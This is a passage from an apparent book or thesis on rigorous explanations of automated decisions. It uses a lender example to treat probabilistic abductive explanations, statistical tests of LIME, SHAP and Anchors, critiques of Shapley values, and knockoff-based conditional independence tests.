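
P(κ(x) = κ(v) | x_S = v_S) ≥ δ

This probability is the precision of a rule, so it again depends on the reference distribution. Lowering δ from 1 to 0.95 can make explanations much shorter, but it also makes them harder to find, because fixing another feature can now make an explanation worse.

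The applicant whose arrears entry has been corrected shows why. Assume again that the three marks are independent and each occurs half the time. "Low income" has a precision of 0.75. Adding the true fact that she has no arrears lowers the precision to 0.5, because now only a flagged postcode can lead to a refusal.

This breaks the deletion algorithm. Suppose δ is 0.7 and the algorithm starts with the postcode. With low income and no arrears fixed, freeing the postcode lowers the precision to 0.5, so the postcode stays. Income stays for the same reason. The absence of arrears can go, which leaves "low income and flagged postcode", but "low income" alone would have been enough. A second pass through the features would fix this example, but Bassan, Huang and Katz report that even an algorithm that keeps removing the least useful feature can stop at an explanation with unnecessary parts.

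Finding a probabilistic explanation without unnecessary parts is NP-hard, even for a single decision tree with independent features. For neural networks and tree ensembles, *Unifying Formal Explanations* also proves that, if a widely held assumption in computer science is true, no efficient method can guarantee an explanation whose length is within any fixed factor of the shortest.

The same paper found that the problem is easier for explanations of a whole model. These use the average probability that two people who share the chosen features get the same decision. For the lender, that average is 50% with nothing fixed, 62.5% with income fixed, 75% with income and arrears fixed, and 100% with all three. Fixing another feature never lowers this average, so simple deletion works. This helps a regulator who wants to know which facts generally drive a lender's decisions, but not an applicant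 who wants to know why the lender refused her.

Individual decisions are easier to explain when the model is linear, meaning that it adds up weighted features. In 2025, Bernardo Subercaseaux, Marcelo Arenas and Kuldeep Meel proposed allowing the software a small margin around the requested probability. Instead of exactly 95%, it might look for the shortest explanation at a level between 94% and 96%. This avoids the hardest part of the task, deciding whether a probability lies just above or just below the target. If all combinations of yes-or-no features are equally likely, the software can also rank the features by how strongly they favour the decision and add them to the explanation in that order. An applicant would get a short explanation and know how far it might fall below the target. The result is narrow in scope but useful, because many credit scores are linear.

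### Impossible records and secret models

The guarantee has to hold for every combination of values of the features outside the explanation, including combinations that no real person could have, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. These impossible records can force extra features into an explanation. An expert can prevent this by giving the solver rules about which records are possible.

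Suppose the lender subtracts overdue payments from income, so that everyone with arrears also gets the low-income mark. Arrears alone then guarantee a refusal, and the applicant's explanation shrinks from two marks to one. But the shorter explanation makes it less obvious that the lender also counted her income. The guarantee also depends on the added rule that arrears imply the low-income mark, and a lender could add a false rule to shorten an explanation or keep a feature out of it. The lender should therefore disclose the rules too.

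Access is a bigger obstacle, because a solver generally needs the complete model, including every weight, and lenders treat this as a trade secret. An outsider could train a substitute model and explain that, as Watson did for COMPAS, but Boumazouza and colleagues note that a guarantee for a substitute need not hold for the original. Proof is possible without the weights in two cases. If a model has only a few yes-or-no features, as in the loan example, running it on every possible record is a proof. If everyone accepts that a model is monotonic, one run per feature is enough. In other cases, the lender or a court-appointed expert has to run the solver, and the applicant must either trust the result or find a way to check it.

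### When no part of a text is sufficient

Every loan record has the same fields, so the whole record is always a sufficient set. Texts vary in length and one can contain another, so even a whole text may not be sufficient. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) examines explanations that quote part of a text as sufficient, meaning that every text containing that part gets the same result. A film review that consists of the word "great" is positive, but "not great" contains the same word and is negative. Therefore no part of the shorter review, nor the whole review, can guarantee a positive label.

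They call an input like "great" a co-bound, meaning that an input with a different label contains it, and prove that sufficient explanations exist for all inputs only if there are no co-bounds. Nine of the ten datasets they examined contain co-bounds. In one of these, a collection of film reviews, 21% of the 66,973 texts are co-bounds, which is unusually common because many of the texts are fragments of longer sentences. The other datasets describe molecules and proteins, so the figures give little indication of how often the problem would arise with job applications or benefit claims.

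The theory still matters for people whom a model rejects because something is missing. If an employer's model accepts every CV that mentions a degree and rejects all others, the line about the degree is a sufficient explanation for anyone it accepts. But no excerpt from a rejected CV guarantees the rejection, because adding a degree would get the CV accepted. A contrastive explanation would help the rejected applicant more, provided it can mention additions as well as changes to what she wrote.

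Some researchers use a weaker test, in which they delete all the text outside the explanation and check whether the result stays the same. Weinbauer and colleagues show that even an explanation with no words in it can pass this test. If a model rejects CVs that don't list a degree, deleting words from such a CV never adds one, so the model still rejects what is left and any excerpt passes. If an employer says that its explanations are "sufficient", an applicant should ask whether it tested them by adding text or only by removing it.

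### Exposing proxies for protected attributes

Abductive explanations can also show whether a decision depended on a protected feature, such as sex or ethnicity. Adnan Darwiche and Auguste Hirth called a decision biased if changing only protected features would alter it. They proved in 2020 that a decision is biased in this sense exactly when every abductive explanation of it contains a protected feature.

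Suppose the law forbade lenders to use postcodes. The applicant with three marks has an abductive explanation without the postcode, "low income and arrears", so her refusal is not biased in this sense. Her other two explanations include the postcode. This proves that the lender's rule uses postcodes and would treat some other applicants differently because of them. Once the lender corrects the arrears entry, the only explanation left is "low income and flagged postcode", so the refusal is biased. A lender could hide this bias by leaving the false arrears on her record.

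In practice, a lender is more likely to remove ethnicity from its records and keep features that are closely connected with it. No abductive explanation can then mention ethnicity. In 2025, Belona Sonna and Alban Grastien proposed a method that adds background knowledge about how the recorded features relate to group membership. It matches a person with somebody from another group who has equal aptitude, meaning a quality that matters for the decision and does not depend on the group, such as the ability to repay a loan. It uses abductive explanations to identify the features that act as unjustified proxies. Sonna and Grastien illustrated the method with cases from the German credit data.

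Suppose that most people in the flagged postcodes belong to one ethnic minority, and that applicants from the majority who are equally able to repay usually live elsewhere. After the correction, the applicant's majority counterpart would have a low income but no flagged postcode, and the lender would approve the loan. Since the postcode is part of the only explanation of her refusal, it acts as a proxy for ethnicity in her case.

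The lender could not dispute what its model does with the two records, because that is proved, but it could dispute the comparison. It might argue that people in the flagged areas repay less often at the same income, or that her counterpart should differ from her in other ways too. These are empirical claims that need the same kind of evidence as a causal graph. A solver can show exactly which of them the discrimination complaint depends on, but not whether they are true.

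## How reliable the explanation of one decision is

An expert who cannot prove an explanation can still test it on a sample of records. The result may be wrong by chance, so both sides need to know how likely that is.

### What makes a test severe

Suppose the lender explains the refusal by claiming that it refuses at least 95% of applicants with low incomes. In the loan example with independent marks, the true figure is 75%. An expert could test the claim by fixing the low-income mark, drawing the other two marks at random from the lender's applicants, and running the model on each draw. The claim passes if every run ends in a refusal.

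This false claim would pass five runs 24% of the time (0.75⁵) and ten runs 6% of the time, which makes ten runs a much more severe test in Mayo's sense.

In this test, a type I error means confirming a rule whose precision is below 0.95, and power is the chance of confirming a rule that reaches it. Ten runs give good power, since a rule with a precision of 0.99 would pass 90% of the time. But a rule with a precision of 0.94 would also pass 54% of the time, so a test that is severe against a badly wrong claim can still be weak against a slightly wrong one.

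LIME and SHAP report no such figures, as Watson complained, and do not show how far from the applicant's record an explanation holds. He suggests estimating the uncertainty by resampling, but concedes this would make the software much slower.

### Sampling, neighbourhoods and retraining

LIME and SHAP usually draw altered records at random, so two explanations of the same decision can contain different numbers. Running the model on more altered records reduces this variation, and repeating the explanation shows how large it is.

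More runs do not help with the choice of neighbourhood, which is how far the altered records may differ from the applicant's own. In the method of Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), the user makes this choice explicitly by setting a parameter σ. A record that differs from the applicant's in d features has a weight proportional to e^(−σd). At σ = 0 all records count equally, and larger values concentrate the sample around the applicant's record.

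In the loan example, "low income, therefore refusal" has a precision of 0.75 at σ = 0. At σ ≈ 1.39, each changed mark divides a record's weight by four, so each of her other two marks stays the same with probability 0.8, and the precision rises to 0.96. The lender could therefore make a rule that fails a 95% standard pass it just by changing σ. Anyone who reports an error rate should also report the neighbourhood used to calculate it.

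If the model has been retrained since the decision, the expert may test a different version from the one used to decide the applicant's case. Even equally accurate models can give different decisions for the same person, which is called predictive multiplicity. An error rate calculated for one version applies only to that version.

### What queries alone can guarantee

An expert who can run the model but not read it can still put firm limits on a rule's precision. Suppose the expert keeps the features in the rule fixed, draws n records independently from the reference distribution, and finds that the decision stays the same in a share p̂ of them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that p̂ is far from the true precision p:

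P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

For an estimate within 0.05 of the truth with 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05 when ε is 0.05. Solving for n gives n ≥ ln(40) / 0.005, or about 737.8, so 738 runs are enough. A margin of 0.01 would take 18,445 runs, because dividing the margin by five multiplies the number of runs by 25.

Showing that a rule has high precision can take far fewer runs. If the true precision is below 0.95, the chance of seeing no counterexample in n runs is below 0.95ⁿ, which first falls under 5% at n = 59. An expert who finds no counterexample in 59 runs can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the precision is at least 0.95.

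But this short test rejects many good rules. A rule with a precision of 0.99 would produce at least one counterexample in 59 runs, and so fail, about 45% of the time. If the expert instead plans 93 runs and allows one counterexample, the type I error rate stays at 5% and the same rule passes 76% of the time. The expert has to choose between these plans before starting, because planning 59 runs, finding one counterexample and then adding another 34 runs raises the type I error rate to about 7.5%.

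These numbers don't depend on how many features the model has or how complicated it is, so the tests are practical even for models that no solver can handle. But a rule can pass the tests and still have exceptions. After 59 runs without a counterexample, as many as one record in 20 could still contradict the rule, and one of those could be a corrected version of the applicant's own record.

### How Anchors searches for a rule

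Finding a good rule is harder than testing one because the software has to compare many candidates. Anchors builds its rule one condition at a time. In each round, it tries adding each available condition to each of the best rules so far, estimates the precision of the resulting rules, and keeps the few with the highest estimates.

To avoid using many queries on poor candidates, Anchors treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, like finding the best of several slot machines by playing them. It calculates a confidence interval for each candidate's precision and directs the next queries to the two candidates whose ranking is least certain, the weakest of the current leaders and the strongest of the others. The search ends when the lower limit of a rule's interval exceeds the minimum precision the user has set.

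The intervals must be wider when several rules are tested than for a single rule, because each extra candidate adds another chance that a wrong rule could pass by chance. In the loan example, each single mark has a 6% chance of getting through ten runs without a counterexample. If the expert tests all three marks separately, the chance that at least one gets through is 16%. If 20 rules each have a 5% chance of passing wrongly and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes wrongly is 64%.

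The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of candidates. A record with 20 features allows 210 rules of one or two conditions, so the expert would test each one at a level of 0.05/210. This raises the requirement from 59 runs without a counterexample to 163 for each rule, or more than 34,000 runs for all of them. Searching with one set of records and then testing the chosen rule once on 59 new ones takes far fewer runs. If that rule fails, the expert needs a correction again to test another.

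Anchors corrects for the number of candidates and for checking the results repeatedly. To interpret her explanation, the applicant would need to know the error rate the user allowed.

The method by Koriche and colleagues offers a guarantee for a weighted sum instead of a rule. The user sets the maximum number of features, k, in the sum, which must match the model's output exactly for the person's record. In one of their examples, a model sets an applicant's interest rate at 8%, and the explanation is that a short credit history added 11 points while a low debt ratio subtracted 3.

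The error of an explanation is the average squared difference between this person's result and the results of other records to which the explanation also applies. For a yes-or-no decision, this is the probability that the decision differs. A proven upper limit on this error holds with high probability, and the sample needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. The limit includes a factor of (1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ, which for two features is 4 at σ = 0 and about 1.6 at σ = 1.39. A larger σ means a smaller neighbourhood, so the guarantee becomes tighter but covers less. In experiments, the method had a consistently lower error than LIME, whose weighted sum often failed to reproduce the model's output even for the person whose decision it was explaining.

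### How much LIME and SHAP vary between runs

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured how much explanations of the same prediction varied between runs, using predictions for 120 people. A random forest predicted from 1994 US census data whether each person earned more than $50,000. Without changing the model, Patel explained each prediction three times with KernelSHAP, a common version of SHAP, and five times with LIME.

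The share of the total attribution given to age typically changed by 0.09 percentage points between two runs of KernelSHAP and by 0.44 between two runs of LIME. Feature rankings were also similar between runs, with a median correlation of 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME (1 would mean identical rankings). The three most important features were usually the same.

This is less random variation than LIME's reputation might suggest, but Patel used many queries per explanation. KernelSHAP tried 1,500 combinations of features, each with 40 background records, and LIME used 5,000 altered records. The results would vary more with fewer queries. The study also covers only one dataset and one model, and its medians do not show how bad the worst cases were.

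Agreement between runs doesn't show that an explanation is accurate either, because two runs can agree closely on a poor approximation of the model. LIME's weighted sum typically accounted for only 55% of the variation in the model's output for inputs similar to a person's, and for less than half of it in a fifth of the explanations.

The way engineers prepare the data can change an explanation much more than random sampling does. Patel replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of one of three equally wide age bands, without retraining the model. KernelSHAP's value for age typically changed 59 times as much as it did between repeated runs. For 94% of people, the value changed far more than it usually did between runs, but the predicted class stayed the same. The predicted class changed for only 5.8%. LIME's value for age changed about three times as much as it did between runs. With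 finer age bands, it mostly changed no more than it did between runs.

SHAP values must add up to a total set by the model's output, so any change in the output appears in them, whereas LIME can absorb it in a constant that users rarely see. Patel therefore doesn't conclude that LIME is the better method. Patel also shows that, for KernelSHAP, grouping ages is exactly equivalent to giving the original model slightly different records, so the new values can be correct for the new input. But someone comparing the influence of age with that of occupation would get a different answer depending on the grouping, which explanations seldom mention.

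### What a confidence interval covers

Repeated runs can also provide a confidence interval for each attribution. If the runs differ only in which combinations of features the software tries, the interval covers only that source of error.

Suppose an expert explains the lender's decision using 40 background records drawn at random from its applicants. The lender refuses half of all applicants, but the refusal rate in a sample of 40 would usually fall anywhere between 35% and 65%. SHAP measures the applicant's result against the sample's rate, so its values shift with the sample. Repeating the calculation a thousand times with the same 40 records would give very narrow intervals around values that may be quite inaccurate. Drawing new background records for each run would include this sampling error in the intervals.

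The interval would still not account for the choice of reference distribution, how the engineers prepared the data, or the possibility that the expert ran the wrong version of the model. It also cannot show whether the attribution answers the applicant's question.

### A precise answer to the wrong question

To keep the arithmetic simple, we compare the applicant with somebody who has no marks. If we add her three marks one at a time, the decision changes from loan to refusal when we add the second. Each mark comes second in a third of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. An estimate from 1,000 random orders would be roughly 0.33 ± 0.03, and using 100,000 orders would shrink the margin to 0.003.

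Correcting the arrears would change nothing, although she might conclude from the number that it would remove a third of the problem. The number is an accurate average over the orders in which she might have acquired the three marks, but she already has all of them.

Two other imaginary lenders would produce the same Shapley values for this applicant. One refuses anyone with at least one mark, and the other refuses only people with all three. Each mark still gets 1/3, because the three marks play equal parts and their values must add up to 1. Nobody could tell from these values which lender had refused her, even though she would have to lose all three marks to get a loan with the stricter lender, two with the original lender, and any one with the more generous lender.

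### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general result of this kind. It applies to every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the output for this person and the average output:

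Σⱼ Φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

Here Φⱼ is the value for feature j, f(x) is the model's output for the person, and E[f(X)] is the model's average output over a baseline group, such as the lender's applicants. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate effects, one for each feature, each feature gets the value it would get if the model contained only that feature's effect.

The user wants to know how the output responds to a limited change in one feature, for example whether a slightly higher income would help. The theorem assumes that the baseline includes some people whose value for that feature lies outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to fit any given pattern inside that range while varying freely outside it, as neural networks of reasonable size are. Under these assumptions, a test that uses only the attributions cannot guarantee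 a power greater than its type I error rate, which means it cannot guarantee better results than random guessing.

The proof constructs two models that differ in the respect the user cares about but receive the same attribution. Suppose two models score applicants on income alone, and both give a person earning €30,000 an approval score of 0.5. Between €25,000 and €35,000, the first model's score rises with income and the second model's falls. Outside that range, we can shape both models so that their average score over all applicants is 0.4. Completeness then requires the attribution for income to be 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 in both cases, so she cannot tell from it whether a small raise would help or hurt her. By changing the average, we could produce any other attribution, including zero for a model that responds strongly to her income.

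The theorem does not cover linear models, for which SHAP answers these questions reliably. It applies to features with a continuous range, although Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would extend to features with more than a few possible values. The three lenders above use yes-or-no marks, so they illustrate the problem, but the theorem does not apply to them.

Bilodeau and colleagues also examined whether SHAP can mislead outside the theorem's worst case, in models not built to deceive anyone. They show that even in a family of very simple curves with one randomly chosen coefficient, the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They also tested neural networks on five ordinary datasets, including one of credit approvals, and on three collections of images.

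For each dataset, the researchers trained ten networks and picked 20 test cases. They then used each attribution method to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. LIME and methods that measure the model's slope at the person's record sometimes did much better on the ordinary datasets, but no method did well on images. This is strong evidence against using SHAP for these two questions, though it doesn't show that SHAP is useless for others.

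The researchers found the correct answers by making 20 copies of each record with different values for one feature and running the model on them. An applicant's expert with access to the model could do the same and would then not need the attribution.

Direct queries require many runs when features may matter only in combination. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that testing whether small changes to ten features could affect the output takes about 20,000 runs, with power above 90% and no false alarms. This assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. Checking a rule's precision with 59 runs avoids this growth only because the rule may have exceptions.

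### Credit for features that played no part

Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang use logic to criticize Shapley values. They call a feature relevant to a decision if it appears in at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) describes a decision tree with four yes-or-no features and a case whose only abductive explanation consists of features 2, 3 and 4. Feature 1 is therefore irrelevant, but it has the largest Shapley value of the four in absolute value. Marques-Silva and Huang calculated the values exactly, so sampling error cannot be the reason.

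A lender could produce the same pattern. Suppose it refuses everyone who applies through a broker, and refuses direct applicants only if they have all three marks. The applicant applied directly and has all three. Her marks guarantee the refusal however she applied, and removing any one of them would get her the loan, so the way she applied is irrelevant. If all 16 combinations of features are equally common, the Shapley value is about 0.23 for each mark and about −0.27 for applying directly.

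The same team's *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) identifies further failures, including relevant features with a Shapley value of exactly zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in models with any number of yes-or-no features. It does not establish how common such models are in practice.

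One reply is that Shapley values and logical relevance measure different things. In the broker example, −0.27 makes sense as a comparison with the average applicant, because applying directly improved her chances, though not enough. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds that people will still read a value of zero as "this feature did not matter", and that earlier papers had encouraged them to do so. This is a fair criticism of how people use SHAP, since an applicant who saw the largest number next to "applied directly" could easily waste her complaint on it. But it doesn't show that the numbers are wrong for the question SHAP was designed to answer.

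*Shapley Revisited* (2025) traces the counterexamples to the lack of a requirement that a feature found in no abductive explanation get a value of zero. It suggests other measures, derived from the Shapley value, that meet this requirement. Under these measures, the way the applicant applied would get zero. Her three marks would still get equal values under each of the three lenders in the earlier comparison, so she would still not learn how many she had to lose.

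### Where the information goes missing

Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, explain both kinds of criticism by looking at interactions. An interaction is an effect that two or more features have together, beyond what they do separately. Any model's output can be split into a constant, the separate effect of each feature, the extra effect of each pair, and so on. The Shapley value divides every interaction equally among the features involved. If f_S is the extra effect of the set of features S, and |S| is the number of features in it, the value for feature i is

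φᵢ = Σ f_S / |S|, summed over all sets S that contain i

For the applicant with three marks, compared with somebody who has none, the three lenders look like this.

| The lender refuses people with | Effect of each mark alone | Extra effect of each pair | Extra effect of all three | Shapley value of each mark | Marks she must lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one mark | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1/3 | 3 |
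| At least two marks | 0 | 1 | −2 | 1/3 | 2 |
| All three marks | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |

In the middle row, the effects of the three pairs add up to 3. The lender can refuse her only once, so the effect of −2 for all three marks together brings the total back to 1. Each mark gets half the effect of each of its two pairs, which adds up to 1, and a third of the −2, which leaves 1/3. The interactions differ completely between the lenders, but the Shapley values do not show this.

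Enouen and Liu prove that SHAP can answer every question about a class of models if and only if none of those models contains interactions. As a practical check, they suggest training an additive model, which only sums separate effects, on the same data. If it is as accurate as the black box, users can generally trust SHAP on that data. Additive models often match the black box on ordinary tables of data, but Enouen and Liu found a large gap in accuracy when classifying photographs of birds.

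Passing the check doesn't guarantee a reliable explanation. When features are correlated, their version of SHAP can contain interactions even if the model is additive. The attributions also depend on whether they explain the score or the decision. For example, an additive model that counts marks and applies a threshold of two would make the same decisions as the original lender, but attributions for the yes-or-no decision would still be 1/3 each.

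A simple solution for many credit models is to explain the score rather than the decision. In the loan example, each mark adds one point regardless of the others, and SHAP reports this correctly. If the lender also discloses the threshold, the applicant can see that she has three points and that two are enough for a refusal, so she would have to lose two marks to get the loan.

### Explanations found in random networks

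In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose signals appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested a very large number of spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some spots matched by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on explaining AI models has the same problem in a worse form. The paper describes a test on BERT, a well-known language model, in which random numbers replaced everything the model had learned. When the randomised model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its internal signals still correlated with whether a review was positive. A simple classifier trained on those signals also predicted this better than chance, which might have suggested that the model understood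 the reviews. The paper also cites work in which maps of the pixels important to an image classifier remained plausible after researchers randomised the network.

Correcting for multiple tests removes the chance correlations, but not every result of this kind. The paper therefore proposes to treat explanations as statistical estimates and test them against a null model, which lacks whatever the explanation is supposed to reveal. An analyst applies the same method to the real model and to B randomised versions of it. If the real result is more extreme than all the others, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 versions are enough to get below 0.05.

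An expert could retrain the lender's model 20 times on shuffled repayment records and compare the original model's attribution for postcode with those of the retrained models. If the original's attribution did not stand out, it would be no evidence that the model had learned a relationship between postcode and repayment. This would help to answer a lender who defends the use of postcodes by saying the model learned it from the data.

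It would not show that the postcode played no part in the refusal. A randomised model still turns inputs into outputs, and an attribution can correctly describe how. If a bank decided loans with a random network, its customers would have as much reason as anyone to ask which facts led to a refusal. A null model is more useful for testing claims about what a model has learned than claims about what produced one decision.

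The paper treats lack of identifiability as the deeper problem. An explanation is identifiable if enough evidence of the kind being used would rule out all the others. Shapley values alone cannot distinguish the three lenders, but testing the applicant's record with one mark removed, and then with two, would tell them apart. In other cases the model itself supports several explanations, as when any two of her three marks are enough for a refusal. More queries will not reveal which pair was the real reason, because no single pair was. The paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits, which for this applicant means all three pairs.

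It also asks researchers to declare which questions an explanation should answer, which forms it may take, and how they measure its errors. It admits that researchers could still choose these to favour a preferred result, but readers would at least see the choice.

### When the model's output is random

So far the lender's model has always given the same answer for the same record. A large language model often does not, because the software usually picks each word at random according to the model's estimated probabilities. An employer that uses such a model to assess a job application could get a rejection on one run and an invitation on the next.

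The rejection then has a probability, and an explanation has to describe what changes that probability. Suppose a model rejects an applicant's CV in 70% of runs, and in 50% of runs after an expert deletes a gap in employment. One run of each version would be nearly worthless as a test. To detect this difference with a type I error rate of 5% and a power of 80%, the expert needs about 93 runs of each version. If deleting the gap lowered the rejection rate only to 65%, the expert would need almost 1,400 runs of each.

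The guarantees from 738 and 59 runs still hold if each run uses a new record and a new random output. The precision then also reflects the model's randomness. A rule can't reach a precision of 1 if the model sometimes accepts people who meet the rule's conditions, so abductive explanations in the strict sense may not exist. For example, even her complete CV doesn't guarantee rejection if the model rejects it only 70% of the time.

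The cause of the one rejection that actually happened is also harder to establish. The probability that the applicant would not have been rejected without the gap is at least (0.7 − 0.5) / 0.7, or 29%, and could be as high as 0.5 / 0.7, or 71%. Further runs would make the rejection rates more precise, but would not narrow this range. The expert might be able to reproduce the original run, and so confirm the rejection, if the employer kept the exact instructions, the version of the model and the random numbers it used. But changing the CV changes the probabilities for each word, so reusing the random numbers would only show what one particular program would have done with them.

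The employer might ask the model why it rejected the applicant, but the model's explanation needs testing like any other claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites several studies in which explanations written by language models did not match the computation behind their answers. If the explanation mentions the gap in employment, the expert can remove the gap from the application and count how often the model still rejects it.

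## Testing whether a feature matters across many decisions

A regulator investigating the lender, or an association complaining on behalf of many applicants, needs evidence about thousands of decisions. Either may ask whether the decisions depend on postcodes, and whether postcodes help to predict repayment, since the lender will probably defend using them on that ground. To answer either question, the analyst has to account for the other features, because people in flagged postcodes may also have lower incomes.

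Two variables X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if, once we know Z, learning X tells us nothing more about Y. In symbols, X ⊥ Y | Z means that

P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) P(y | z)

for every value z that can occur. Suppose that 80% of the lender's low-income applicants rent their homes and 40% of the others do, and that tenancy has no other connection with the three marks. The lender then refuses 58% of tenants and 38% of homeowners, so tenancy and refusal are clearly related. But it refuses 75% of low-income applicants and 25% of the others, whether they rent or own. Refusal is therefore independent of tenancy given income.

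Postcodes fail the same check, because among applicants with exactly one other mark, the lender refuses everyone in a flagged postcode and nobody elsewhere. This comparison is easy because income and arrears marks divide the applicants into only four groups. Real records contain exact amounts and dozens of features, so hardly any two people match on all the other features.

### Conditional predictive impact

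*Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Watson and Wright, 2019), later a chapter of Watson's thesis, proposes a test based on a feature's conditional predictive impact. This is the average rise in a model's error when a knockoff replaces the feature.

A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that relates to the other features just as the original does, but contains no extra information about the outcome. Formally, swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all features and knockoffs unchanged, and the knockoffs must be independent of the outcome given the original features. To make a knockoff of the postcode mark alone, an analyst could find how often people with the same income and arrears live in flagged postcodes, then draw a new mark with that probability.

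The test has five steps:

1. Train a model on part of the data to predict the outcome.
2. Create a knockoff postcode for every record in the rest of the data.
3. Calculate the model's error on each of these held-out records twice, once with the real postcode and once with the knockoff.
4. Subtract the error with the real postcode from the error with the knockoff, and average the differences.
5. Test whether the average is greater than zero.

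If L is the measure of error, f the model, zᵢ a held-out record and z̃ᵢ the same record with the knockoff, the difference for that record is

Δᵢ = L(f, z̃ᵢ) − L(f, zᵢ)

With many records, Watson and Wright use a t-test, which divides the average difference by its standard error, s/√n. Suppose the error rises by 0.004 on average over 1,000 held-out loans, and the differences have a standard deviation s of 0.05. The standard error is then about 0.0016, and t is about 2.5. If postcodes added nothing, a t at least this large would occur about 0.6% of the time.

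With few records, the analyst uses Fisher's exact test. If the postcode makes no difference to anybody's error, the labels "real" and "knockoff" are interchangeable within each record. The analyst calculates the average for every way of swapping the labels, 1,024 ways for ten records, and counts how many of these averages are at least as large as the actual one.

The meaning of the result depends on whether the analyst chooses repayment or the lender's decision as the outcome. Suppose repayment depends only on income and arrears, but the lender also counts postcode, and the three features are independent. A knockoff postcode differs from the real one half the time, and the postcode decides the case for half of all applicants, so replacing it changes a quarter of the lender's decisions. But the lender's rule makes as many mistakes as before, because the real postcode didn't help predict repayment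 either. With repayment as the outcome, the conditional predictive impact is therefore zero, even though many people were refused a loan because of their postcode.

An analyst who wants to know what the lender does should therefore use its decisions as the outcome. Without access to the lender's model, the analyst can train another model to predict those decisions from the applicants' records. A positive result is evidence that the decisions depend on postcodes, but it may also reflect a fact that the lender used and the records omit. Watson's substitute for COMPAS has the same weakness.

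### How the test performed

Watson and Wright simulated 10,000 datasets, each with 1,000 records and ten correlated features whose effects on the outcome ranged from zero to strong. They applied the test with a linear model, a random forest, a neural network and a support vector machine. At a significance level of 5%, the test controlled the type I error rate with all four models. Power reached 100% for the stronger effects, except when they used the linear model on nonlinear data.

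That exception matters in a dispute because a lender could obtain a reassuring result by testing with a poor model. A model that cannot represent the effect of postcodes will not get worse when a knockoff replaces them. This can also happen by accident. When Watson and Wright analysed house prices in 506 districts of Boston, the share of houses built before 1940 significantly improved the support vector machine's predictions but had almost no effect on the linear model's.

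The simulations compared the conditional predictive impact with three other tests. The generalised covariance measure, which looks for a correlation left over after accounting for the other features, had the most power on linear data but almost none on nonlinear data. Leaving a feature out and retraining was usually cautious, but it produced too many false positives with a neural network on nonlinear data. A method based on the analysis of variance reported an effect for an irrelevant feature in up to 100% of the simulations. The conditional predictive impact performed best on nonlinear data.

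The largest application used 94 breast cancer samples with measurements of 13,064 genes. Watson and Wright tested whether each of 2,609 groups of genes helped to identify an aggressive type of tumour, and found 660 that did. Two popular older methods found 137 and 74. Many of the top results made biological sense, but the true number of relevant groups is unknown. The older methods test for any association, while this one tests only for information that the other genes do not supply, so one would expect it to find fewer groups. The high count could reflect better detection or more false positives.

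### Other ways to remove a feature

An analyst can also remove postcodes from the data, retrain the model and compare its errors with those of the original. This shows directly how well the lender could predict repayment without postcodes. But it requires a new model for every feature. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) also explain in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* that two separately trained models may differ in accuracy for reasons unrelated to the missing feature.

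Permutation importance avoids retraining the model by shuffling one feature's values among the records, without accounting for how they relate to the other features. Like marginal SHAP values, it may therefore rely on records of people who could not exist, and the model's mistakes on those records could make an irrelevant feature look important.

Replacing a feature's values while preserving its relation to the other features avoids this problem. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that, with enough data, such a method scores an irrelevant feature close to zero if either the prediction model or the procedure for generating replacements is accurate. Retraining gives the same result only if both of its models are accurate.

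*Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026), by the same team, criticises the t-test. If a feature is irrelevant and the model has learned not to use it, replacing it changes almost nothing. The differences and their variance then shrink towards zero together, and the usual justification for a t-test fails. This apparently did little harm in Watson and Wright's simulations, but it means their test has no general guarantee on its error rate for a dataset of a given size.

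The proposed remedy is to create two artificial versions of the feature, one predicted from the remaining features and one predicted from those features plus the outcome, with random variation added to both. If the feature is irrelevant, knowing the outcome doesn't help to predict it, so the two versions are equally likely to produce the larger error. The analyst can test this without assuming a normal distribution, and can use the same records for training and testing. In simulations with 300 records and 50 features, the test had more power than a comparable one that had to split the data. It controls the error rate exactly only if the analyst knows the true averages used in the predictions. For estimated averages, the researchers offer partial proofs, a conjecture and simulations.

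When there are many features, the analyst may care less about each test than about the false discovery rate, the expected share of irrelevant features among those reported. The original knockoff filter, which Rina Barber and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2015, controls this rate. It gives each feature a score W for how far it outperforms its knockoff. An irrelevant feature is as likely to score below zero as above, so the number of strongly negative scores indicates how many of the strongly positive ones are false. For a target of 10%, the filter reports every feature that scores at least t, where t is the smallest threshold for which

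(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

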